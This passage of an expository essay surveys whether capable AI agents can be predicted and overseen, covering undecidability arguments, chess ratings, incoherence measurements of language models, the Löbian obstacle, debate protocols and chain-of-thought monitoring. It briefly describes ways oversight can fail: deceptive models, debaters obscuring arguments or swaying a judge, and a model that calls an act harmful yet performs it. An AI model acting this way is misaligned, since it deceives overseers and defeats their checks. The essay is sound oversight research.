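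Another experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. A thousand players each met the same 20 people and could cooperate or not at each meeting. In all 100 runs, the winner was someone who had switched between the two. But the players switched at random. If ten of the 20 people cooperate, a player who always or never cooperates earns ten points, while one who switches at the right moments can earn up to 20. About half the players switched, so the luckiest of them was likely to come first every time.

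### Does each gain in intelligence reduce predictability?

In a 2023 essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that there is a gradual trade-off between intelligence and predictability. On this view, an agent becomes harder to predict with every improvement, long before it is smarter than any person. Their reason is that intelligence depends on the ability to predict. We can set out the argument in terms of the agent's model of the world:

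1. A more intelligent agent has a better model of its environment.
2. The agent's actions depend on its model, so a forecaster has to work out what the model will predict.
3. A better model is harder for a forecaster to reproduce.
4. So an agent's actions become harder to predict as its intelligence grows, and a forecaster with a worse model cannot predict them all.

Better models are not always harder to reproduce. Suppose a bridge has collapsed and the only other way across the river is a ferry. Someone who knows this can predict that a well-informed driver will take the ferry, but not what a badly informed driver will do. Accurate models of the same world tend to agree, while inaccurate ones can be wrong in many different ways. An agent that learns more becomes harder to predict for forecasters who lack its new knowledge, but may become easier to predict for those who already have it.

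Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no method could predict with certainty whether a highly intelligent agent will stay within some acceptable set of outcomes:

1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates.
2. A method for predicting whether an agent will behave acceptably would have to be simpler than the agent.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent could use any such method on itself, and would then know the result in advance.
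4. So no such method exists.

They admit that this fails for probabilities, since people can be fairly confident, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Even certainty is sometimes possible. A chess program that discards illegal moves before choosing will certainly make a legal one, and it can establish this without computing which move it will choose.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the good regulator theorem, a result from 1970, to cast doubt on probabilistic forecasts as well. They take it to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as that system. But according to Brcic and Yampolskiy, the theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal controllers, and a controller can be good enough without being optimal.

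Kuhn restated the case more briefly in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* and received two useful replies. One reader agreed that few programs can be analysed without running them, but objected that inferring "unsafe" from "unpredictable" requires a definition of safety, which Kuhn had not given. Another said that nobody had ever known anything in advance for certain, so giving up hope of a guarantee changes little. Kuhn answered that the problem is harder than it looks, because people cannot know an AI system's goals without predicting some of its behaviour. That may be right, but it does not show that the relevant behaviour becomes less predictable as intelligence increases.

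### Undecidability

Another group of arguments starts from the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use it to argue that no program could reliably stop a superintelligence from harming people:

1. No program can decide, for every program T and input I, whether T halts when it runs on I.
2. For any T and I, we can write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms someone. It does harm if and only if T halts.
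3. A program that could recognise every harmful program would therefore solve the halting problem.
4. So no program can recognise every harmful program.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program on any input, and conclude that nobody can compute when to stop it. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to other properties of a program's behaviour. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

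The proof does not depend on intelligence. The harmful program has two instructions, and if we replace "harms someone" with "prints a 7", the same reasoning shows that there is no general test for whether a program prints a 7. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, there is also no general method for deciding whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators.

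Alfonseca and colleagues themselves use the busy beaver problem to show how small an unpredictable program can be. The problem asks how much a machine with a given number of internal states can write before it halts. One five-state machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, and when they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever halt. They argue that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, must be harder to analyse. But size alone does not make a program hard to analyse, because a program a billion lines long may halt at its first line. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof, so people can sometimes analyse particular programs even where no general method exists.

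People can also verify useful programs. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, grants that people can completely check a fixed program for noughts and crosses from its source code. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think a superintelligence would have to be too general to verify this way.

However, a system that can run any program may still be predictable in some ways. For example, a computer might run any program a user supplies but only be able to print the result on paper. Nobody can say in general what it will print, or whether it will print anything, but anyone who inspects the wiring can tell that it will never unlock a door. The theorem applies only to behaviour that depends on the result of an arbitrary computation.

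The theorem also concerns a test that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A cautious test could allow only programs with a proof of harmlessness. It would never let a harmful program through, although it would block many harmless ones. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that developers would still have to show that a generally intelligent system can be proved harmless, and they know of no promising way to do this. But that difficulty comes from the variety of things a general system can do, and a simple program that runs whatever code it receives poses the same problem.

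### Agents that respond to forecasts

Legg showed that any given predictor fails on a sequence in which each term is the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. A person can try the same thing by raising their right hand when someone announces that they will raise their left. This takes no intelligence, since a lamp wired to do the opposite of an announced forecast would succeed just as well.

Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), made a bolder claim about forecasts that remain secret. As Lewis and Richardson summarise it, the claim does not depend on chance in physics or on gaps in the predictor's knowledge, and it applies to a suitable robot as well as to a person. The argument imagines someone who wants to avoid doing whatever the predictor expects:

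1. The predictor can have all the facts, laws and computing time needed to predict what the avoider will do.
2. The avoider can have everything needed to repeat the predictor's calculation.
3. The avoider can then work out the secret forecast and do the opposite.
4. So the forecast is wrong, even though the predictor had everything needed to make it.

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor and the avoider cannot both have enough time to finish their calculations. To forecast the avoider, the predictor has to work through the avoider's calculation, which includes an attempt to work through the predictor's. If the predictor has time for far more calculation, it can follow the avoider's attempt until the avoider runs out of time, and then see what the avoider does. If the avoider has far more time, it can finish working out the prediction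 and do the opposite. A person can therefore defeat some predictors but not every possible one.

Secret forecasts can also fail because the forecaster acts on them. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, studied perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Each player tries to predict the other's next move from their past moves, then chooses the best response. The opponent can observe that response and react to it, which may make the original prediction wrong.

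Matching pennies illustrates the problem. If the player who wants the coins to match thinks there is a 60% chance the opponent will show heads, that player's best response is to show heads every time. The opponent notices and switches to tails, which makes the 60% forecast badly wrong. When the first player switches to tails too, the opponent has a reason to go back to heads.

Foster and Young proved that in some games no learning rule allows perfectly rational players to predict their opponents, even approximately. For a positive fraction of the time, the probability that a player assigns to the opponent's next action is far from the true one. Both players are perfectly rational, so the failure is not due to one being smarter than the other. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that stricter assumptions can make the players predictable. The result also depends on the forecaster's own moves influencing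 the opponent, so it does not cover an outside observer who keeps their predictions private.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to be legible

An agent has reason to be unpredictable when others could use predictions of its behaviour against it. Frosini gives the example of a rabbit that zigzags across a field to escape a fox. A more capable agent may recognise more of these situations, but responding to them takes little intelligence, as the rabbit and the keyed player of matching pennies show.

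Agents that need to coordinate have reason to be legible, meaning easy for others to predict. Frosini mentions a driver who gives traffic light colours a private meaning. That driver would be hard to predict and would soon crash. A builder who wants repeat business gains from finishing on the promised date. A threat or a promise works only if others expect the agent to carry it out.

Many agents have reasons to be predictable to some and unpredictable to others at the same time. A football team hides its next play from its opponents and signals it to its own players. An agent may also be predictable for a while to profit from a surprise later. For example, a swindler may repay twenty small loans on time so that the lender will offer a large one, which the swindler intends to keep.

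## The argument that smarter agents have more predictable results

Yudkowsky accepts Vinge's principle, which concerns an agent's next action, but he argues that the skill that makes an agent's moves hard to predict also makes their results easier to predict. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as a forecaster grows more confident in an agent's skill, they become less sure what the agent will do and surer what its actions will lead to. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would choose moves aimed at winning.

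*Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of an amateur watching Garry Kasparov play a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". The amateur can only guess a move by looking for the best one, so the guess for any position is the same whichever player is about to move. Believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the amateur's forecast of who will win. Similarly, the passenger being driven to the airport would predict arriving there from any starting point in the city, although the turns would be different.

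### An opponent that plays at random

Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a human opponent estimates the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The opponent therefore has the same forecast for either program's next move, but expects to do much better against RandomBlue.

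Suppose that ten times in a game, two moves look equally good to the opponent, but one loses. The opponent gives each move a 50% chance every time. If Deep Blue can tell the moves apart, it avoids the losing one all ten times. RandomBlue has a one in 1,024 chance of doing so. The opponent knows that Deep Blue's choices depend on facts about the position that the opponent can't work out, but the probabilities for single moves don't include this knowledge.

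If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to do worse, because Deep Blue must have rated that move above the alternatives, and its ratings are better than the opponent's. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a poor one, so the opponent should expect to do better.

### Ratings as forecasts of results

Chess ratings put numbers on these expectations. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

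E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If we ignore draws, we can also measure uncertainty about the winner in bits, with 1 bit for a coin toss.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a small language model, QUEEN, whose estimated chess rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training. Its expected score against an opponent who stayed at 1782 would have risen from 0.5 to 0.995. The paper estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, both much larger general-purpose models, so QUEEN should score about 0.97 against the first and 0.95 against the second.

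The formula doesn't use any information about how the players choose their moves, but it can be very accurate. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a set of chess networks and their matches against other public models. Based on games against Stockfish, one of these networks was rated 1837 and a language model called C1-4B was rated about 1110. The formula predicts from these ratings that the network will score 98.5% against C1-4B, and the network scored 98.6%.

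Forecasts for closer matches were worse. Two models called ChessLFM and Otter were rated 2001 and 2021 in games against Stockfish, but both lost their matches against two *CHSM8* networks rated 1890 and 1903. The formula had given them expected scores between 64% and 68%. A single rating cannot capture how one player's style suits another's weaknesses. Ratings from different sources also may not be comparable. *CHSM8* puts QUEEN at 2354, which is 343 points below the figure from Bhaskar and colleagues. Mixing the two scales could give one of two equal players an expected score of 88%.

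### How often weaker models guess a strong engine's move

We can compare forecasts of moves with forecasts of results using the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish. Their small networks matched Stockfish's top move about 63% of the time, and another of the same size, trained to name the move directly, was right in 57% of test positions. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so all of these networks did far better than chance, but even the better ones would get about 15 moves wrong in a 40-move game.

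In their tournament, a network of this size with more training was rated 2025, and Stockfish was rated 2711. That difference gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.98, so it should win at least 96% of the games. A forecaster who relied on such a network would often be wrong about Stockfish's next move but hardly ever about the winner.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim about results, but there is less support for the claim that moves become harder to predict as skill rises. Ruoss and colleagues also varied how long Stockfish spent on each evaluation and trained a separate network on each version. The networks predicted the engine's choice 62.2% of the time when it had 0.05 seconds and 63.0% of the time when it had 0.5 seconds. But because each network was trained on the version it predicted, this doesn't show how well a forecaster would do if its knowledge stayed the same while the agent improved.

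Weaker players are not necessarily easier to predict. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves chosen by the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with those played by humans. Strong versions of the engine matched the human move at most 46% of the time. One version rated 2700 matched it 40% of the time, whether the people were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The engine is designed to choose good moves, not to imitate people, so the result shows only that a much stronger player's moves are a poor guide to what people will play.

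### Goals the forecaster has to infer

In chess, a forecaster knows from the rules what both players want. In most other situations, the forecaster has to infer the goal, and Arbital suggests doing this from the agent's record. If a short description covers the results of an agent's past actions, similar results are likely in the future. The method's weakness is that several goals may fit the same record. A swindler who repays small loans on time, for example, has the same record as an honest borrower.

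Some intermediate results are predictable even if the final goal is not. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it was built to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Agents with very different goals have reason to use the same means, which researchers call instrumental convergence. This lets us forecast, for example, that an agent will secure a supply of energy, but not what it will do with the energy.

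### Strategies the forecaster cannot list

Even a forecaster who knows an agent's goal may not know what means are available to it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or say precisely what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

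An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than the forecaster, because it may search among options that people rarely consider. Yudkowsky thinks most stories about algorithms doing surprising things are examples of this. He also describes a strong form of uncontainability, in which the agent uses facts that the forecaster doesn't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cool house would understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, even if they studied it before anyone switched the machine on.

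The eleventh-century owner could still predict that a visiting engineer from our time would make the house cool, but not that the solution would need a constant supply of electricity or blow hot air at the neighbours. A forecaster in this position may not even know which side effects to ask about.

Yudkowsky points out that games as simple as noughts and crosses are an exception only while the players are limited to moves within the game. A player that can send radio signals or bribe a bystander is acting in the real world, where nobody can list all the options.

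### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can learn about an agent's choices in a new setting by watching it in a familiar one. The paper assumes that the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. It also assumes that the model gives the correct effects of every action in the familiar setting. The observer sees the situations, actions and results, but not the model. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

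The main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar setting, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Of all patients, 20% have this level and recover under treatment A, and 40% do under treatment B. The system then moves to a hospital where every patient takes a second drug that holds blood pressure at this level.

The old data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new level. Treatment A might therefore cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients in the new hospital, and treatment B anywhere from 40% to 100%. B's advantage could be as high as 0.8 or as low as −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. In general, if z stands for the fixed level,

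lowest possible advantage of B = P_B(z and recovery) − [P_A(z and recovery) + 1 − P_A(z)]

If 90% of the original patients had already had this level, and 20% of all patients had it and recovered under A while 70% had it and recovered under B, B's lowest possible advantage would be 0.7 − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4. The observer could be certain that the system would choose B. The agent is easier to predict when the new conditions were already common in the old setting.

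Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the original data exactly. Under the first, A cures 20% of patients at the new hospital and B cures 80%. Under the second, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. If the first is true but the agent has learned the second, it will choose A, and only 20% of patients will recover. So even if an agent is perfectly competent in a familiar setting, its choice in a new one may be unpredictable and the result may be bad.

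The bounds change with what the observer can assume. A positive number in either column would rule out the other treatment:

| Situation | Lower limit on B's advantage | Lower limit on A's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model is exactly right in the familiar setting | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be off by a total of 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
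| The new patients are older, and 90% have the blood pressure level | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| Blood pressure works differently in some unspecified way | −1.00 | −1.00 |

A limit of −1 means the observer has learned nothing. Bellot and colleagues proved that the limit is always −1 if the agent knows that something has changed but nobody has specified how. It is also −1 if the observer knows nothing about how the agent's real goal relates to the measured one.

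Watching the agent succeed in several different settings tightens the bounds, because fewer causal models fit everything it has done. To that extent, broad competence makes an agent's choices more predictable. It also helps to know something about the causal structure, such as that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. But some questions still can't be answered. Under a standard definition of fairness, based on what would have happened if the person had belonged to a different group, any behaviour is compatible with an agent that considers its decisions perfectly fair.

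These limits apply to observers who see only the agent's behaviour. Someone who could inspect its internal model might rule out many of the alternatives.

### Whether capable agents pursue goals consistently

Predicting results from a goal works only if the agent pursues that goal consistently. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned whether smarter agents do so in a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He asked five people to rank 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what they do. Within each category, the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered smarter.

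The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and an observer who can't work out a clever agent's goal may conclude that it has none. According to one reply to the essay, an agent can look less coherent because it is more goal-directed and reacts less mechanically to its immediate surroundings. The survey is therefore better evidence about how intelligent agents look to people than about how they work.

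Sohl-Dickstein and others then measured coherence in AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ between runs. "Incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose answers are right on average but scattered scores 1.

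The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are now several generations old. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 runs each. Incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When the runs on any one question were split by length, errors were much more incoherent in the longer half than in the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

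Model size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at identifying the target than at reaching it reliably.

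In the forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that "incoherence" is a misleading name. A superhuman model that almost never erred could score close to 1, because the measure ignores how often errors happen. RobertM also notes that Gemma 3 models became more coherent with size on four of five groups of questions. Replying to the post, one of the researchers defended the main findings but apologised for sloppy writing in the blog post that accompanied the paper. Another suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

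The measure also has a problem for forecasting failures. If an agent fails a task with probability p, always in exactly the same way, and error is measured by squared distance, its incoherence is 1 − p. An agent that did the same harmful thing in one run out of ten would score 0.9, although a forecaster could describe its failures perfectly. The researcher who defended the findings replied to RobertM that a deceptive model would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about one unwanted outcome, but that is true only if it does so in most runs of the same task.

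*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the effect might come from the questions rather than the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the result but argues that it combines failures with different causes and remedies. The first objection matters more for explaining the errors than for forecasting them, since errors after long reasoning are harder to foresee whatever the cause.

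An agent's results can be predictable even when its errors are incoherent. Suppose one agent succeeds 99% of the time, and its failures are spread evenly over a thousand outcomes. Another succeeds 60% of the time and always fails in the same way. The first agent's errors are almost entirely incoherent, but a forecaster has 0.18 bits of uncertainty about its result, compared with 0.97 bits for the second. Greater skill can make an agent's results more predictable overall while making its remaining failures harder to predict.

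### Forecasting success on particular tasks

Developers can forecast a model's average performance before they build it. According to Hägele and colleagues, a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of its number of parameters N:

loss ∝ N^(−α)

If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21% lower. You can infer little from this about any single task, because many combinations of successes and failures can produce the same average.

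For single tasks, the forecaster also needs a measure of difficulty. The website Lichess rates each chess puzzle as if it were an opponent, based on how often players solve it. The puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used were rated from 399 to 2867. A forecaster can compare a player's rating with a puzzle's just as they would compare two players' ratings, although a network may find some puzzles easy that people find hard.

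Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, a measure that does not depend on people. Smaller models in the family also tended to reason longer about the questions that the largest model reasoned about longest, and accuracy fell as the reasoning grew longer. One model's behaviour can therefore help predict which questions another will get wrong, at least within a family.

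Variation between runs limits any such forecast. If a model answers a question correctly in half its runs, a forecaster without the random seed can predict whether the next run will be correct no better than chance. Averaging makes the result more predictable. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of up to 32 runs, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size. Averaging works for questions, but an agent that has sent a payment or deleted a file usually can't go back and average over other attempts.

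### Models' forecasts of their own behaviour

Another way to forecast an agent is to ask it what it will do. The chess model QUEEN outputs its best move and then a predicted line of play, including the opponent's replies. Bhaskar and colleagues tested these lines for mistakes. Their test shows whether the lines are good chess, but not whether QUEEN would play its later moves when it reached those positions.

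A model's forecast of its own behavior is of little use if it changes each time someone asks for it. Hägele and colleagues asked models safety questions, including some about how they would react to a threat to their continued operation or a change to their training. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run to one question about being disconnected. On the science questions, they asked the leading models for the probability that each option was correct, so that the models could express doubt instead of committing to an answer. The stated probabilities still varied from run to run, and this variation accounted for more of the error when the reasoning was longer.

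Even a stable answer may not match what a model does. A model could call an act harmful every time someone asks and still carry it out during a task. A forecaster can rely on such statements only after comparing them with the model's behaviour.

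## What this means for overseeing capable agents

An overseer judges whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable, but overseers differ in what they need to know. Suppose an agent maintains a bank's software. One manager wants to know every change before the agent proposes it. Another wants to check each change before it goes live. A third only wants to be sure that the agent never moves customers' money.

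The deeper an agent is, the more computation it takes to know every change in advance. A forecaster who lacks the agent's stored results has to repeat the computation that produced them or find a shortcut. A distilled model of the agent takes less computation, but it may be wrong in the rare situations where a forecast matters.

The manager can check a change without predicting it, by examining it before letting it take effect. Checking a deep result takes a lot of work if it comes without evidence that shortens the check. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, however long it took to solve. But someone told only that the first player can force a win at Connect Four has to do about as much work to confirm it as to discover it.

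Overseers can sometimes rule out a kind of behaviour without knowing what the agent computes. If a bank gives its agent no credentials for moving money, the agent cannot move any directly, although an employee with those credentials might act on its advice. The halting problem shows that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever behave in a given way, and Legg proved that some true statements about what a predictor can learn have no proof. Neither result stops engineers from building an agent whose limits are easy to verify.

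### Approving a more capable successor

Vinge's principle implies that an agent designing its own successor, like a human overseer, has to judge the design without foreseeing every choice the successor would make. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe this problem, which they call Vingean reflection, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They contrast a military drone, which engineers could verify against a list of rules, with an AI general that runs an entire war and invents strategies nobody has listed.

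According to Arbital, the successor's observations and actions appear only "inside quantifiers" in formal models. The parent agent proves one statement about all the successor's possible actions, such as "whatever the successor does will be safe", without working out which action it will take. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) was an early design for an agent that relies on proofs in this way. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as able to rewrite any part of its own code once an internal search has found a proof that justifies the change.

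Suppose the successor acts only after proving, in some formal system T, that its action is safe. The parent can then argue as follows:

1. If the successor takes an action, it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step causes trouble if the parent also reasons in T. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. Suppose P is "pressing this button is safe". A parent that could prove the second step for every action could then also prove that pressing the button is safe, along with every other action, however dangerous. A trustworthy system therefore cannot prove that every action it proves safe is in fact safe. MIRI's researchers call this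 the Löbian obstacle.

The parent could use a stronger logic than its successor, since a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then reason in a weaker logic than the last, which is a problem when successors are meant to be more capable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a different problem with trusting successors without proof, in which agents put off a task forever because they always trust their future selves to do it later.

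Other proposals change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once statements can refer to themselves, and offers two consistent replacements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reasoning as a partial way around the obstacle, although Soares and Fallenstein report that early probabilistic logics had many of the same difficulties. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results on Vingean reflection so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any option above a fixed threshold.

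The obstacle arises because the parent has to trust proofs it has not seen. If the successor hands over each proof before acting, the parent can check it and reach the same conclusion in its own logic, without assuming anything about proofs in general. The parent then doesn't have to predict the successor's actions, but it has to be present to check a proof before each one.

### Checking an argument nobody could foresee

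In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published that month, the proof was ready on 18 October, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. Mathematicians had sought a proof for 35 years, so nobody could have predicted what the models would write.

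Lean can nevertheless confirm the argument mechanically. A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by a fixed set of rules. This check doesn't require understanding waves or trusting whoever wrote the proof. It goes through the finished proof only once, while an exhaustive search for a proof can take astronomically long. People still have to read the theorem's formal statement and definitions to make sure they mean what the mathematicians intended, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

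This works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out that developers have trained models largely on tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing proofs or code with tests, and that many other tasks have no such check. Their example is an agent carrying out a social science study. The agent should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then report the most surprising one, but the person who assigned the study may never have written that down, so the finished paper could meet every written requirement and still be misleading.

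A check also can't prevent harm that happens before it. A false proof can be rejected before anyone relies on it, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment. Holding actions back for review works only if a delay is acceptable, which it isn't for a car in traffic. Even when there is time, an overseer who approves a plan relies on a forecast of its results, and some results take years to appear. In both cases, the overseer needs either a good forecast of outcomes or a design that rules out the worst ones.

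### What a limited judge can learn from a debate

Many questions have definite answers but no proof short enough for a person to read. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed settling such questions through debate. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides which model has won.

Connect Four shows why this might work. Böck's program considered 4.5 trillion positions to find out who wins. But if two perfect players take opposite sides of that question and play the game out, a judge who knows only the rules will see the answer within 42 moves, because the player who is right about the result can always force it.

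*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the general result that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that also grows as a power of that length. Solving them may take exponential time, so the judge can learn answers that would take far too long to work out directly.

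The judge also has very little to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the result of every step in a computation and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the computation uses s logic gates, the judge reads at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a circuit with a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits, 40 to find the disputed gate and three for its two inputs and its output. The same method works for every problem that debate can settle efficiently, and the number of bits the judge reads grows only as the logarithm of the question's length.

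The honest debater, however, has to carry out and write down a trillion steps. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The deep computation still has to be done, but by the debaters instead of the judge.

Debaters with limited computing power face the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose one debater claims that a very large number is prime. The other can quickly test the number and see that it is not, but finding a factor may be infeasible. The first debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The second knows that one of these claims must be false but cannot tell which, and so loses a debate about an easy question. A protocol from 2024 avoids this by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but debate then saves much less work.

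*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different set of rules. A prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and an estimator only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover gains by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is far off, so it gains almost nothing from the obscure argument.

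The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor of order

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²

where q is the number of smaller claims at each split, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels and η is the error allowed in the prover's expected reward. The part that depends on q is 128 when each claim splits into two and more than ten billion when it splits into ten. The honest side's costs are therefore comparable to its opponent's only if each split is small.

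The honest prover also needs a stable argument, one that small errors in the individual claims are unlikely to overturn. A correct argument that is too fragile fails under the rules, because it can't be distinguished from a false one. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the original definition of stability.

Li and colleagues simplified the rules and strengthened the guarantee. Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug by claiming that two thirds of them do. If most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those she cites. Bob can pick one of the cited studies at random and has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she instead claims that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single error would reverse the result, so Bob can win by objecting that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

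If Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false claim at each of d levels, he needs about ρ^d attempts, multiplied by a logarithmic factor to be almost certain of success. With ρ = 4 and three levels, ρ^d is 64, even if each split has 99 claims and the full argument therefore has 970,299 claims at the lowest level. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 guarantee, by contrast, held only on average, and the estimator's strategy had to suit the particular prover.

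Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that answers questions. Fragile arguments therefore still require many attempts. In a chain of deductions where every step matters, ρ equals the number of claims at each split, so the protocol requires as many attempts as there are steps. This is a serious restriction for deep computations, because a single wrong step can change their result.

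The theorems also assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can influence how a judge interprets true evidence by choosing how to present it. Experiments with real judges have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the second change could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

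### Reasoning that has to appear in writing

An overseer may learn more from how an agent reached a result than from the result. Language models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a task needs more successive steps than a single pass through the network allows, the model has to do some of the work in that text, where an overseer can read it.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much computation a model can do in sequence between readable points, which are places where a person could read the contents, such as written words. The paper represents the whole computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through a readable point.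 Adding four numbers, for example, has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added.

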